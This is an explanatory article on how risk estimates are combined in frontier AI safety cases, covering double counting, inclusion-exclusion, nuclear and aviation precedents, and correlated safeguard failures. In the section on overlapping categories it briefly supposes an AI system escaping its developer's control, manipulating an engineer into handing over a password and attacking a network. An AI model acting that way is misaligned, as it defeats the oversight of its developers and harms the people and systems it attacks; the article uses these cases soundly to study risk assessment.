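# Double counting and hidden dependence when separate risk estimates are combined in AI safety cases

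## Safety cases, risk models and the probabilities they combine

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted the format in 1965, and engineers have since used it in aviation, defence, healthcare and self-driving cars. Since 2024, researchers and AI developers have been adapting it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

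A safety case for an AI system often rests on several probabilities that different people estimated by different methods: how likely the system is to have a dangerous skill, how likely someone is to misuse it, and how often a safeguard fails. To judge the whole system, an analyst has to add, multiply or average these numbers, and each operation is valid only under certain conditions. Double counting occurs when the same possible event or piece of evidence enters the total more than once. Two events are dependent if learning that one occurred changes the probability of the other. An analyst who overlooks dependence can get a total that is far too low or too high.

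### What a safety case contains

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system and the conditions of its use, for example a model that anyone with a free account can use online while an automated monitor flags suspicious activity. A case for that setting does not cover the same model with the monitor switched off. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's example, risk is unacceptable if the system's probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 10⁻⁷ or more per year.

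The arguments form a hierarchy. The top level is a claim, such as "this system does not pose unacceptable risk". Below it are subclaims that together imply it, and the bottom level is evidence, such as test results, expert consultations and reports from outsiders who tried to break the safeguards. Buhl and colleagues sketch an "inability argument", in which the developer claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer supports this by listing the capabilities that would make serious harm possible and giving evidence that the system lacks each of them.

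Such a document contains two kinds of probability that readers easily confuse. One is the probability that harm occurs, like the 10⁻⁷ above. The other is the assessor's confidence, which is the probability that a claim in the case is true; one minus that probability is the assessor's doubt. Buhl and colleagues want developers to state their confidence in each claim and in the conclusion, but how to derive confidence in the conclusion from confidence in the claims is contested.

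### What a risk model adds

A risk model is a set of scenarios leading from a hazard to harm, with a probability and a severity for each. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modeling into two linked tasks, building the scenarios step by step and then estimating how likely and how bad each one is. They stress that an AI model's score on a capability test is an input to risk modeling. A high score on a hacking benchmark gives an analyst some information about the hazard, but not about who would attack, whom they would attack or what would stop them.

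Developers writing a safety case look for the smallest body of evidence that credibly supports their claim, while risk modellers try to map all the important ways things could go wrong. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat a risk model as possible evidence for a safety case rather than as the same thing. If a developer claims that it has identified, estimated and mitigated all key hazards, the risk model's scenarios and probabilities can support the first two parts of that claim. Touzet and colleagues also repeat a warning from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that a logically neat case for safety can hide failure scenarios nobody examined.

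Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, drawing on traditional safety engineering. In that field, risk assessment underpins the safety case from design until the system is retired, whereas AI safety cases have mostly consisted of tests on a finished model shortly before release. If Feakins and colleagues are right that a good safety case is built on risk assessment, then a mistake in combining the risk model's numbers is also a mistake in the safety case.

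### Three questions and two kinds of tree

Risk modellers still use the definition in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers form a set of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), each giving a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance whenever the two products match.

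Engineers answer these questions for reactors and spacecraft with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The landmark PRA is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

An event tree starts from an initiating event and runs forward in time, splitting at each point where a safeguard works or fails. For example, a criminal might try to shut down a hospital's computers by using a chatbot to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of a serious attempt in a given year is 0.25. The chatbot wrongly helps in 0.1 of attempts. When it does, the developer's monitoring fails to stop the user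 with probability 0.4. An attacker who gets past both safeguards then succeeds with probability 0.1.

| Outcome in a given year | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No serious attempt | 1 − 0.25 | 0.750 |
| The model refuses | 0.25 × 0.9 | 0.225 |
| The model helps, monitoring stops the user | 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.015 |
| The help gets through, the attack fails | 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.009 |
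| The attack shuts the hospital's computers | 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.001 |

The five outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every case, so their probabilities sum to 1. The last row, together with a measure of the damage, is one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes, which it joins with AND and OR gates. It can supply the 0.4 in the table. Monitoring fails if an automatic classifier misses the conversation (probability 0.2) OR if the human reviewers' backlog is too long for them to act in time (0.25). If these two causes are independent, both occur with probability 0.05, and the OR gate gives 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.4. Harmful help reaches the criminal only if the refusal AND the monitoring both fail, which gives 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. An engineer would also list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that let the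 harmful help through. The two here are a failed refusal with a missed conversation and a failed refusal with a backlog.

No list of scenarios is complete, as critics of the Reactor Safety Study emphasized. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" for everything the analysts had not thought of, and giving it its own probability. The evidence for that probability is that nothing in the category has happened yet, which is informative for a reactor design that has operated for many years but much less so for an AI model released last month.

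### Conditional probability and two kinds of uncertainty

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A once B is known to have occurred:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

A and B are independent if knowing that B happened doesn't change the probability of A, that is, if P(A | B) = P(A). P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B) only if A and B are independent. In the hospital example, the 0.4 for failed monitoring has to be a conditional probability, the probability that monitoring fails in conversations where the model has already been talked into helping. These conversations may be quite unlike the average one.

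PRA practitioners also separate two kinds of uncertainty. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from the randomness of events and epistemic when it comes from gaps in what the analysts know. If a chatbot gives in to some fraction of disguised requests, uncertainty about which requests get through is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether the true rate is one in ten or one in three is epistemic, and more testing can help settle it. Kaplan and Garrick combined the two by treating the rate as a frequency that one could measure over many trials, then drawing a probability curve over its possible values.

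Drouin and colleagues split epistemic uncertainty further, into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty concerns the input numbers, such as that rate of one in ten. Model uncertainty arises when there are several defensible ways to represent something and experts don't agree on which is right. Completeness uncertainty covers whatever the analysis leaves out, knowingly or not. Touzet and colleagues judge that uncertainty about AI is largely epistemic, because there is little historical data, outsiders have little access, and developers train these systems without a blueprint of how they work inside.

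Epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent even when they have no physical connection. Suppose two safeguards fail independently at the same unknown rate. An analyst who sees one fail has reason to think the rate is high, and should raise the probability that the other fails too. The failures are therefore dependent for anyone who does not know the rate, even though they are conditionally independent, meaning independent once the rate is fixed. Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Drouin and colleagues advise that analysts must correlate the uncertainties in the probabilities of two or more events when those probabilities come from the same data.

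### Adding, multiplying and pooling

Analysts add probabilities when harm can come about through different scenarios. The general rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

so plain addition is right only if the scenarios cannot occur together. Kaplan and Garrick put this condition in a footnote: the categories should be mutually exclusive, and no event should appear in more than one. Imagine that one team models "criminal uses the chatbot to write ransomware and shuts the hospital's computers" and another models "criminal uses the chatbot to write deceptive emails and shuts the hospital's computers". Each arrives at 0.001 per year. Many real attacks would use both. If the probability of an attack that uses both is 0.0006, the probability of a shutdown by either route is 0.0014, and adding the two figures gives 0.002. The error can only run upward, since the term left out is a subtraction.

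Reactor engineers often don't subtract the overlap, because their component failures are so rare that it is negligible. The fault tree above has failure probabilities in the tens of per cent, so the overlap matters. Adding the probabilities of its two minimal cut sets gives 0.02 + 0.025 = 0.045, but the correct figure is 0.04.

Multiplication serves for steps that must all happen, whether they are stages of an attack or safeguards that must all fail. The rule that always holds is

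P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. Touzet and colleagues report an AI version of this rule from Wisakanto and colleagues. In that version, the probability of a harmful scenario is the probability that a capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, times the probability that harm follows if someone does. An analyst may drop the conditions only where the events are independent.

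In the hospital example, suppose that the classifier's miss rate of 0.2 came from a test on plainly worded requests. The requests that get past the model's refusals are mostly disguised, and the same disguise may well get them past the classifier. If the classifier's miss rate on those requests is 0.8, monitoring fails with probability 0.8 + 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.85, and the yearly risk rises from 0.001 to about 0.0021. The error comes from applying a miss rate measured on plainly worded requests to disguised ones, even though each measurement was correct. Dependence can also lower the combined probability. For example, if disguising a request took dozens of odd messages, the classifier might catch those users more often than others.

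The same problem arises with repeated attempts. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a model that detects phishing. A simple calculation assumes that every attack has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. But attackers learn from their failures, so the calculation understates the chance that an attack eventually gets through.

Pooling combines several pieces of evidence that bear on one claim. The simplest form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds on the claim by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds on the claim that the chatbot cannot give useful help with ransomware. A test finds no such ability, a result four times likelier if the claim is true. The odds become 4 to 1, a confidence of 80 per cent. A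 second test with the same result and strength raises them to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

That last step assumes that the two tests share no source of error, or more exactly, that their results are independent given that the claim is true and also given that it is false. If both teams used the same prompts, and those prompts were too poor to bring out a skill the model has, the second test adds almost no evidence and the assessor should stay near 80 per cent. Averaging several experts' judgments depends on a similar condition, because it cancels only the errors that differ between experts.

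Kaplan and Garrick's treatment of turbine failures at a power plant shows how to avoid double counting. They base the starting probability on general engineering knowledge and the record of similar plants, and only then add the plant's own record as new evidence, so they count each item only once.

### The legal demand for risk modelling

Since August 2026 these conditions have had some legal weight in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes how signatories can do this. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission also draws on the Code when judging providers who choose another route.

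Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) undertake both systemic risk modelling and systemic risk estimation. They will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the state of the art for risk modelling, and they found no consensus on a definition in September 2026. California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit also leave the details of method largely open.

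Enforcement has begun all the same. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

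Developers began adopting safety cases before the law could compel them to. Touzet and colleagues record that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks, and developers have since begun to issue safety cases and risk reports. A regulator will have trouble comparing these documents. For biological risk, GovAI found that providers differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats.

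## Overlapping risk categories

Two risk categories overlap if some possible event belongs to both, as with the ransomware and deceptive-email scenarios in the hospital example. Overlap is harmless when each category is considered separately, but it matters when an analyst adds the categories' probabilities to find the chance that anything on the list will happen.

Suppose a developer estimates a 3 per cent chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack in the coming year and a 2 per cent chance of losing control of its model. These add up to 5 per cent. But a single event could be both, for example if a model that its operators can no longer shut down breaks into a power company's network. Suppose the chance of such an event is 1 per cent, and the chance of two unrelated events in the same year is small enough to ignore.

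| What happens in the year | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack, with the model under control | 2% |
| Loss of control, with no cyberattack | 1% |
| Both in one event | 1% |
| Neither | 96% |

The first three rows are mutually exclusive, so the true chance of at least one harmful event is 4 per cent. The 5 per cent figure includes the third row twice.

If the two categories were independent, the overlap would be 0.03 × 0.02, or 0.06 per cent, and adding their probabilities would only slightly overstate the combined risk. The overlap is much larger here because a third of the cyberattack probability comes from events in which the developer has lost control.

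### Inclusion-exclusion

For two categories the correction is to subtract the overlap once. Mathematicians call the general rule inclusion-exclusion. For three categories it is

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

An event in all three categories is counted three times in the single terms and subtracted three times in the pairs, so the last term adds it back once. Suppose the developer adds a third category, harmful manipulation of people by AI, at 2 per cent. It overlaps with cyberattack by 0.8 per cent and with loss of control by 0.6 per cent, and the probability of an event in all three categories is 0.5 per cent. The plain sum is now 7 per cent. Subtracting the three pairwise overlaps (1, 0.8 and 0.6) gives 4.6 per cent, which is too low. Adding back the 0.5 gives the correct total, 5.1 per cent.

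The inclusion-exclusion rule needs an estimate for every combination of categories, which means seven estimates for three categories, 15 for four and 1,023 for ten. Hardly anyone has that many, so in practice analysts either accept the plain sum or design categories that cannot overlap.

If the individual probabilities are right, their sum is an upper bound on the chance of at least one event, however many categories there are. The overestimate is largest when all the categories describe the same events, in which case the sum is too high by a factor equal to the number of categories.

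Adding the probabilities of the risk categories gives a good approximation of the total risk when the probability of an event that belongs to more than one category is small compared with that total. Small probabilities ensure this only if the categories are independent or close to it. Ten independent categories at 1 per cent each add up to 10 per cent, and the true figure is 9.6 per cent. At 10 per cent each, the sum is 100 per cent and the true figure is 65 per cent. But if two categories describe the same event in different words, the sum is twice the true probability, even when each probability is one in a million.

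### Reactors that fail together

Nuclear analysts can add the estimates for the end states of a single event tree because those end states are mutually exclusive by construction, like the five outcomes in the hospital table. But two trees that start from different initiating events, or that describe different reactors, may contain the same accident, so their end states are not guaranteed to be mutually exclusive.

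Many nuclear sites have several reactors, and analysts have mostly studied them one at a time. The International Atomic Energy Agency acknowledges in the foreword to its *Probabilistic Safety Assessment Benchmarks of Multi-unit, Multi-reactor Sites* (2024) that analysts have often represented the risk of a whole site by summing the risks of its units. The usual measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage a reactor's fuel. As VTT, a Finnish research centre, explained in 2017, at a site with two reactors, each reactor's frequency already includes the accidents that damage both at once.

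Suppose that two reactors at one site each have a core damage frequency of 10 per million years, and that 2 of those 10 accidents would damage both reactors. Adding the two frequencies gives 20 accidents per million years, but the site would have 18, with 8 at the first reactor alone, 8 at the second alone and 2 at both.

Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, draw this as two overlapping circles. They work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose study covers a site with two nearly identical reactors, two connected pools of spent fuel and a store of dry casks. To estimate the overlap between the reactors, they start from the minimal cut sets for one of them. For each cut set they take the frequency of core damage, keep the fraction that comes from initiating events affecting both reactors, and multiply by the chance that the second reactor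 fails as well. That last factor is itself a case of inclusion-exclusion:

chance that the second reactor fails = c + q − cq

Here c is a "coupling factor", the chance that the failure at the first reactor extends to the second, and q is the chance that the second suffers core damage independently. Cooper and Kuritzky set c at 0.2 for most failures with a common cause. With an invented q of 0.001, the combined factor is 0.2008, nearly all of it from c.

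Data on such joint failures are scarce, so Cooper and Kuritzky deliberately chose high values for c. This is cautious for estimating how often both reactors will fail. But if someone subtracts that estimate from the sum of the two reactors' risks, too large an overlap makes the chance of any accident at the site look too small.

Adding the reactors' separate risks also misrepresents how bad the accidents are. The IAEA notes that the sum omits interactions between reactors during a severe event and the effect of equipment they share. In 2011 a single tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and emergency crews had to deal with all three at once. The sum overstates how often a site will have an accident, and it doesn't show that some of those accidents will involve several reactors.

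Overlap can also enter through the data. Among the events that could affect both reactors, Cooper and Kuritzky list weather-related losses of outside power and, as separate items, wind events and earthquakes. A hurricane that brings down the power lines is both a weather-related power loss and a wind event. Suppose general records show four losses of outside power per hundred years of reactor operation, one of them from a hurricane. If a separate hurricane study adds another one per hundred years, the total in the model rises to five because the hurricane losses are counted twice. The analyst has to remove them from either the general data or the hurricane study. Power losses from earthquakes need the same treatment.

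### One in a billion

Aircraft regulators have used the same arithmetic in reverse, starting from a total and dividing it among categories. Their categories are failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft that one or more failures can cause, such as the loss of all flight displays. In the United States, a failure condition that would kill several people must have a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour.

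An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces this number to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated roughly that 10 per cent of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together. Analysing every hazard to show that the total stayed below this level was onerous, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

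10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

This division works whether or not the failure conditions overlap. Since a plain sum is an upper bound, 100 conditions that each meet the limit cannot together exceed 10⁻⁷. But the division depends on the number of conditions. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, could reach 3 × 10⁻⁷.

In 2011 the FAA used the same steps for small single-engine aeroplanes. It started from one fatal accident per ten thousand flight hours in poor visibility, again attributed a tenth to the aeroplane's systems, and assumed about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. This gave a limit of 10⁻⁶ for each condition, and the FAA added that aeroplanes with considerably more than ten might get a stricter limit. Regulators do not always redo the count for a new kind of aircraft. According to *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*,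 an article in the aviation trade magazine Vertical, European regulators planned to apply 10⁻⁹ to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities. That limit assumes 100 failure conditions, the number for a typical large aircraft. If one of the new aircraft had only 20, its total would be limited to 2 × 10⁻⁸, five times stricter than the original target of 10⁻⁷.

The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so the result also depends on how engineers divide failures into conditions. A condition with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fails, even with the factor of three that the FAA tolerates. If engineers split it by cause into five conditions of 10⁻⁹ each, all five pass, although the aircraft is no safer. Conversely, four conditions that each pass at 10⁻⁹ fail if they are merged into one at 4 × 10⁻⁹. The FAA does not rely on the calculated probability alone.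 It allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable, and does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It also warns that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

That warning matters for AI because researchers use the aviation limit as a model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the limit as a concrete threshold and converts it to one catastrophic event every 114,155 aircraft years. That figure is correct for one failure condition. For an aircraft with 100 such conditions, the limit allows one event in about 1,140 years of continuous flight.

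An AI developer that borrowed the method would have to track how many scenarios share the limit. Buhl and colleagues use an example limit of 10⁻⁷ per year, which allows 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each of four risk areas if divided equally. If the staff responsible for one area listed ten scenarios and tested each against 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, all ten could pass while that area's total risk reached 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 2.5 times the limit for the whole system.

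### Lists of AI risks

Lists of AI risks overlap a great deal. Jackson and colleagues note that many entries overlap in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks from AI systems. This repetition adds only a little reading time for someone checking whether they have missed a hazard. But anyone who gave each entry a probability and added up the probabilities would get a meaningless total, because a hazard with five entries would count five times as much as an equally likely hazard with one.

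The EU's Code of Practice has a much shorter list of four systemic risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These areas overlap because they classify events by different attributes. The chemical and biological area concerns the type of weapon, cyber offence concerns the method of attack, and loss of control concerns who is directing the AI system. If terrorists use a model to break into a laboratory's computers and steal the means to make a pathogen, the event belongs under both biological harm and cyber offence. If an AI system escapes its developer's control, talks an engineer into handing over a password and uses it to attack a network, the event belongs under loss of control, harmful manipulation and cyber offence. A provider that adds its risk estimates for the four areas can therefore count the same event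 more than once, even if it assessed each area properly.

A thorough search for hazards makes duplicates more likely. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) guides assessors through a taxonomy that covers an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace causes forward from the system and backward from the harm. Someone who works forward from hacking skill and backward from a failed power grid may well describe the same chain of events twice. Merging duplicates before computing any total avoids counting them twice without narrowing the search.

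A problem like the hurricane one can arise when estimating how much AI adds to cyber risk. Murray and colleagues estimate how much damage cyberattacks would do without AI and then how much AI changes that. Jackson and colleagues warn that data on attacks carried out without AI will become harder to find as attackers build AI into their work. A "no AI" baseline taken from recent records may already include AI-assisted attacks, in which case adding the effect of AI would count it twice.

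### Removing the overlap

The simplest remedy is to sort events by a single attribute that has exactly one value for each event. In the example at the start of this section, the developer could sort by who directs the system. Loss of control would stay at 2 per cent, and the cyberattack category would include only attacks that humans direct, which also have a probability of 2 per cent. The sum would then be the correct 4 per cent.

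Sorting by several attributes also prevents overlap if each attribute has only one value per event. Murray and colleagues classify cyberattacks by actor (from hobbyists to the most capable states), target and "vector", the type of attack. Their lists yield 560 combinations. But an attacker may get in with a deceptive email and then exploit a software flaw, so the attack has two vectors and fits two combinations. The analyst needs a rule for such cases, such as classifying each attack by the vector that first gave access.

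Often the overlap lies in a step that several paths have in common. Suppose an attacker can enter a network through a deceptive email, with probability 0.9, or through a software flaw, with probability 0.8, and that these are independent. Either way, the attacker must then disable the backups, which works with probability 0.1. The two paths have total probabilities of 0.09 and 0.08. Combining those totals as if the paths were independent gives

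1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.163

The combined estimate of 0.163 cannot be right, because no attack succeeds unless the attacker disables the backups, and the chance of that is only 0.1. Murray and colleagues compute shared steps directly instead of combining path totals. The chance of getting in at all is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, and multiplying by the shared step gives 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098. Combining the path totals therefore overstated the risk by two thirds. This method is correct if the shared step has the same outcome whichever way the attacker got in. If each way in brought an independent attempt at the backups, 0.163 would be correct.

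In other cases the attacker has to choose between mutually exclusive routes. Murray and colleagues give the example of a thief who can smuggle data out through a hidden network channel or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but cannot switch afterwards without risking exposure. The analyst multiplies each route's chance of success by the probability that the attacker picks it, and adds the results.

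Double counting can make a risk look smaller as well as larger. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a single path, so an obstacle counted in two steps lowers the estimate twice. Suppose the chance of escaping detection is 0.5, and an expert has already allowed for detection when estimating the chance of installing malicious software. Adding a separate "avoid detection" step then halves the estimated risk a second time. For this reason, Murray and colleagues leave out steps that repeat an earlier failure mechanism.

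### Gaps

Removing overlap can leave a gap if no one is responsible for counting the joint event. The developer in the first example might have one team for cyberattacks and another for loss of control. If both teams learn about the overlap, each might drop the joint event from its estimate, believing that the other will keep it. The cyberattack team would then report 2 per cent and the loss-of-control team 1 per cent, for a total of 3 per cent. The plain sum overstated the risk by one percentage point, but this total understates it by one point, which is worse in a safety case.

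Larger gaps come from scenarios that nobody modelled. Murray and colleagues narrowed down their 560 combinations by dropping implausible ones and favouring types of attack with a historical record. They concede that this biases the selection toward familiar attacks, but think it may be justified over 12 months, when new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk. Their method can also include a "leak" term, the probability that the outcome occurs by some path outside the model, but they set it to zero for simplicity.

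Kaplan and Garrick add an "other" category to the list of scenarios to cover any that have not been identified. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving ample buffer in the assessed risk for "unknown unknowns". A separate category with its own probability seems better than a general margin because readers can see and dispute it, although people tend to give such leftover categories too little weight. The list can at least be complete in form if it includes an "other" category and assigns each joint event to only one category.

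It is an open question how many scenarios are enough, and the experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe had no objective test for it. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts have established taxonomies, and there are no historical cases of loss of control to check a list against. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. Lower bounds can help in comparing safeguards, but they are poorly suited to safety assurance, where a developer needs to show that the risk is no higher than some level.

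If the listed scenarios overlap, a plain sum over an incomplete list is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the total risk. Suppose the estimates for two listed categories sum to 5 per cent, but the true risk from the two together is 4 per cent because they overlap. If unlisted events add half a percentage point, the total is 4.5 per cent and the sum is too high. If they add two points, the total is 6 per cent and the sum is too low. The analyst cannot tell which way the sum errs without estimating both the overlap and the omissions.

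Some analysts try to close the gaps by letting one scenario stand for a wider class. For setting risk thresholds, Murray and colleagues suggest modeling a representative scenario and then working out how it relates to the broader category. This can reintroduce overlap. A ransomware attack on a hospital might stand for all attacks on healthcare, and a state's attack on a power grid might stand for all attacks by states. The two original scenarios don't overlap, but both classes include an attack by a state on a hospital.

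### The same loss in two scenarios

An analyst can remove every overlap between events and still count a loss twice. Suppose one scenario is an attack on a power company that does $100 million of damage, including $30 million because a hospital without electricity has to close. Another is a separate ransomware attack that closes the same hospital, also at a cost of $30 million. No event belongs to both scenarios, but if both attacks happen in the same week, the hospital closes only once. Adding the two losses gives $130 million, although the actual damage is $100 million.

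Analysts can add expected losses even when events overlap, provided that each loss is counted in only one scenario. A scenario's expected loss is its probability times its damage. If a cyberattack and a loss of control would each do $1 billion of damage, the developer with a 3 per cent chance of the first and a 2 per cent chance of the second has expected losses of $30 million and $20 million. There is a 1 per cent chance of an event that is both. If such an event does $2 billion of damage, $1 billion in each scenario, the correct total is $50 million, even though 5 per cent overstates the probability that at least one of the two happens. If it does only $1 billion of damage and both teams have counted it, the correct total is $40 million.

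An accident at two reactors can cause some harms that add up and others that overlap. It may release twice as much radioactive material as an accident at one, and adding the two releases is then correct. But the neighbouring town evacuates only once, so adding the two evacuation costs counts the same cost twice.

One way to prevent double counting is to record losses by who bears them and calculate each victim's total loss for each combination of events. The record also has to track payments between victims. If an attack costs a hospital $10 million and its insurer reimburses $6 million, listing $10 million under healthcare and $6 million under finance gives a total of $16 million, even though the attack caused only $10 million in losses.

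## One uncertain capability behind many failure scenarios

Risk estimates for scenarios that don't overlap can still be hard to combine, because they may all depend on the same unknown. Most scenarios in an AI risk model depend on the system's capability level, meaning how well it can do the tasks the scenario requires, and nobody knows that level exactly. If a system turns out to be better at hacking than its developer believed, attacks on hospitals, power companies and banks all become more likely. Safeguards that the developer tested on the assumption that the system was weaker may also fail more often.

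To keep this connection, an analyst has to work out the combined risk at each possible capability level and only then average over the levels. Let c be the capability level, f(c) the probability density that describes the analyst's uncertainty about it, and pᵢ(c) the probability that safeguard i fails if the level is c. The probability that all n safeguards fail is

P(all fail) = ∫ f(c) × p₁(c) × p₂(c) × … × pₙ(c) dc

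Capability c varies continuously, while each safeguard either holds or fails, and pᵢ(c) is the probability that safeguard i fails at capability c. The formula assumes that the safeguards are independent given c, not overall. An analyst who asks for a single failure rate per safeguard and multiplies the answers is averaging each pᵢ(c) over c before multiplying, which generally gives a different result from the formula.

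### Hazard and fragility curves

Nuclear analysts have done this calculation for earthquakes since about 1980. An earthquake shakes every pump, tank and battery rack in a reactor building at the same time, so their failures are clearly related. The analysts start with a hazard curve, which gives how often per year shaking at the site is expected to reach or exceed each intensity. The slope of this curve gives how often shaking close to any one intensity occurs, which corresponds to f(c). Each component has a fragility curve, which gives its probability of failing at each intensity and corresponds to pᵢ(c). The analysts combine the fragilities at each intensity, weight each result by how often that intensity occurs, and add up the weighted results.

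Suppose a reactor has two identical pumps. In any year there is a 1 per cent chance of moderate shaking, in which a pump fails with probability 0.05, and a 0.1 per cent chance of strong shaking, in which it fails with probability 0.6. Each pump's yearly failure probability is then 0.0005 + 0.0006 = 0.0011. Squaring that gives about 1.2 in a million for the loss of both pumps. The correct figure, if the pumps fail independently at a given intensity, is

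0.01 × 0.05² + 0.001 × 0.6² = 0.000385

which is more than 300 times higher.

Fixing the intensity does not remove all the dependence. Two pumps of the same design, bolted to the same floor, may have the same weakness and sway in the same way. According to *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)* (Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analysts usually assume that identical neighbouring components all fail if one does, and that different or distant components fail independently. For the two pumps, assuming joint failure gives 0.0011, almost three times the figure above. Budnitz and colleagues consider the assumption of joint failure sometimes too pessimistic and the assumption of independence sometimes too optimistic. They recommend splitting the variation in each component's strength and response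 into a part shared with other components and a part specific to that component.

An AI risk analyst has the same problem even after holding the capability level constant, because safeguards can share weaknesses unrelated to capability. The analyst needs separate variables for the common-cause failures that result.

### The covariance term

For two safeguards there is a simple expression for the error. Since p₁ and p₂ both depend on the unknown c, they are themselves uncertain quantities. Write E[ ] for an average over f(c). The covariance of p₁ and p₂ measures whether they tend to be above their averages at the same capability levels:

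Cov(p₁, p₂) = E[(p₁ − E[p₁]) × (p₂ − E[p₂])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[p₁p₂], minus E[p₁]E[p₂] twice, plus E[p₁]E[p₂] once. Rearranging,

E[p₁p₂] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] + Cov(p₁, p₂)

The left side is the correct probability that both safeguards fail. Multiplying the averages leaves out the covariance. If greater capability weakens both safeguards, the covariance is positive and the product underestimates the risk.

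The dependence between safeguard failures can also be negative. Suppose one safeguard is the model's own judgment, and a more capable model is better at recognizing a disguised request. Capability is high with probability 0.1. This safeguard fails with probability 0.2 if capability is low and 0.05 if it is high, while a second safeguard fails with probability 0.01 if capability is low and 0.5 if it is high. The average failure probabilities are 0.185 and 0.059, and their product is 0.0109. The correct probability that both fail is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0043, so multiplying the averages overstates the risk by a factor of about 2.5.

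George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described the nuclear version of the problem in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). A plant may have two valves of the same type, with the same failure rate, and the analyst may be unsure what that rate is. If the analyst gives each valve its own separate uncertain rate, the calculation includes cases in which one valve has a high rate and its twin a low one, which cannot happen if the valves really share a rate. The same value has to go into both places. The covariance then becomes the variance of the shared rate p:

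E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

This is the state-of-knowledge correlation again, on which EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, gives analysts guidance.

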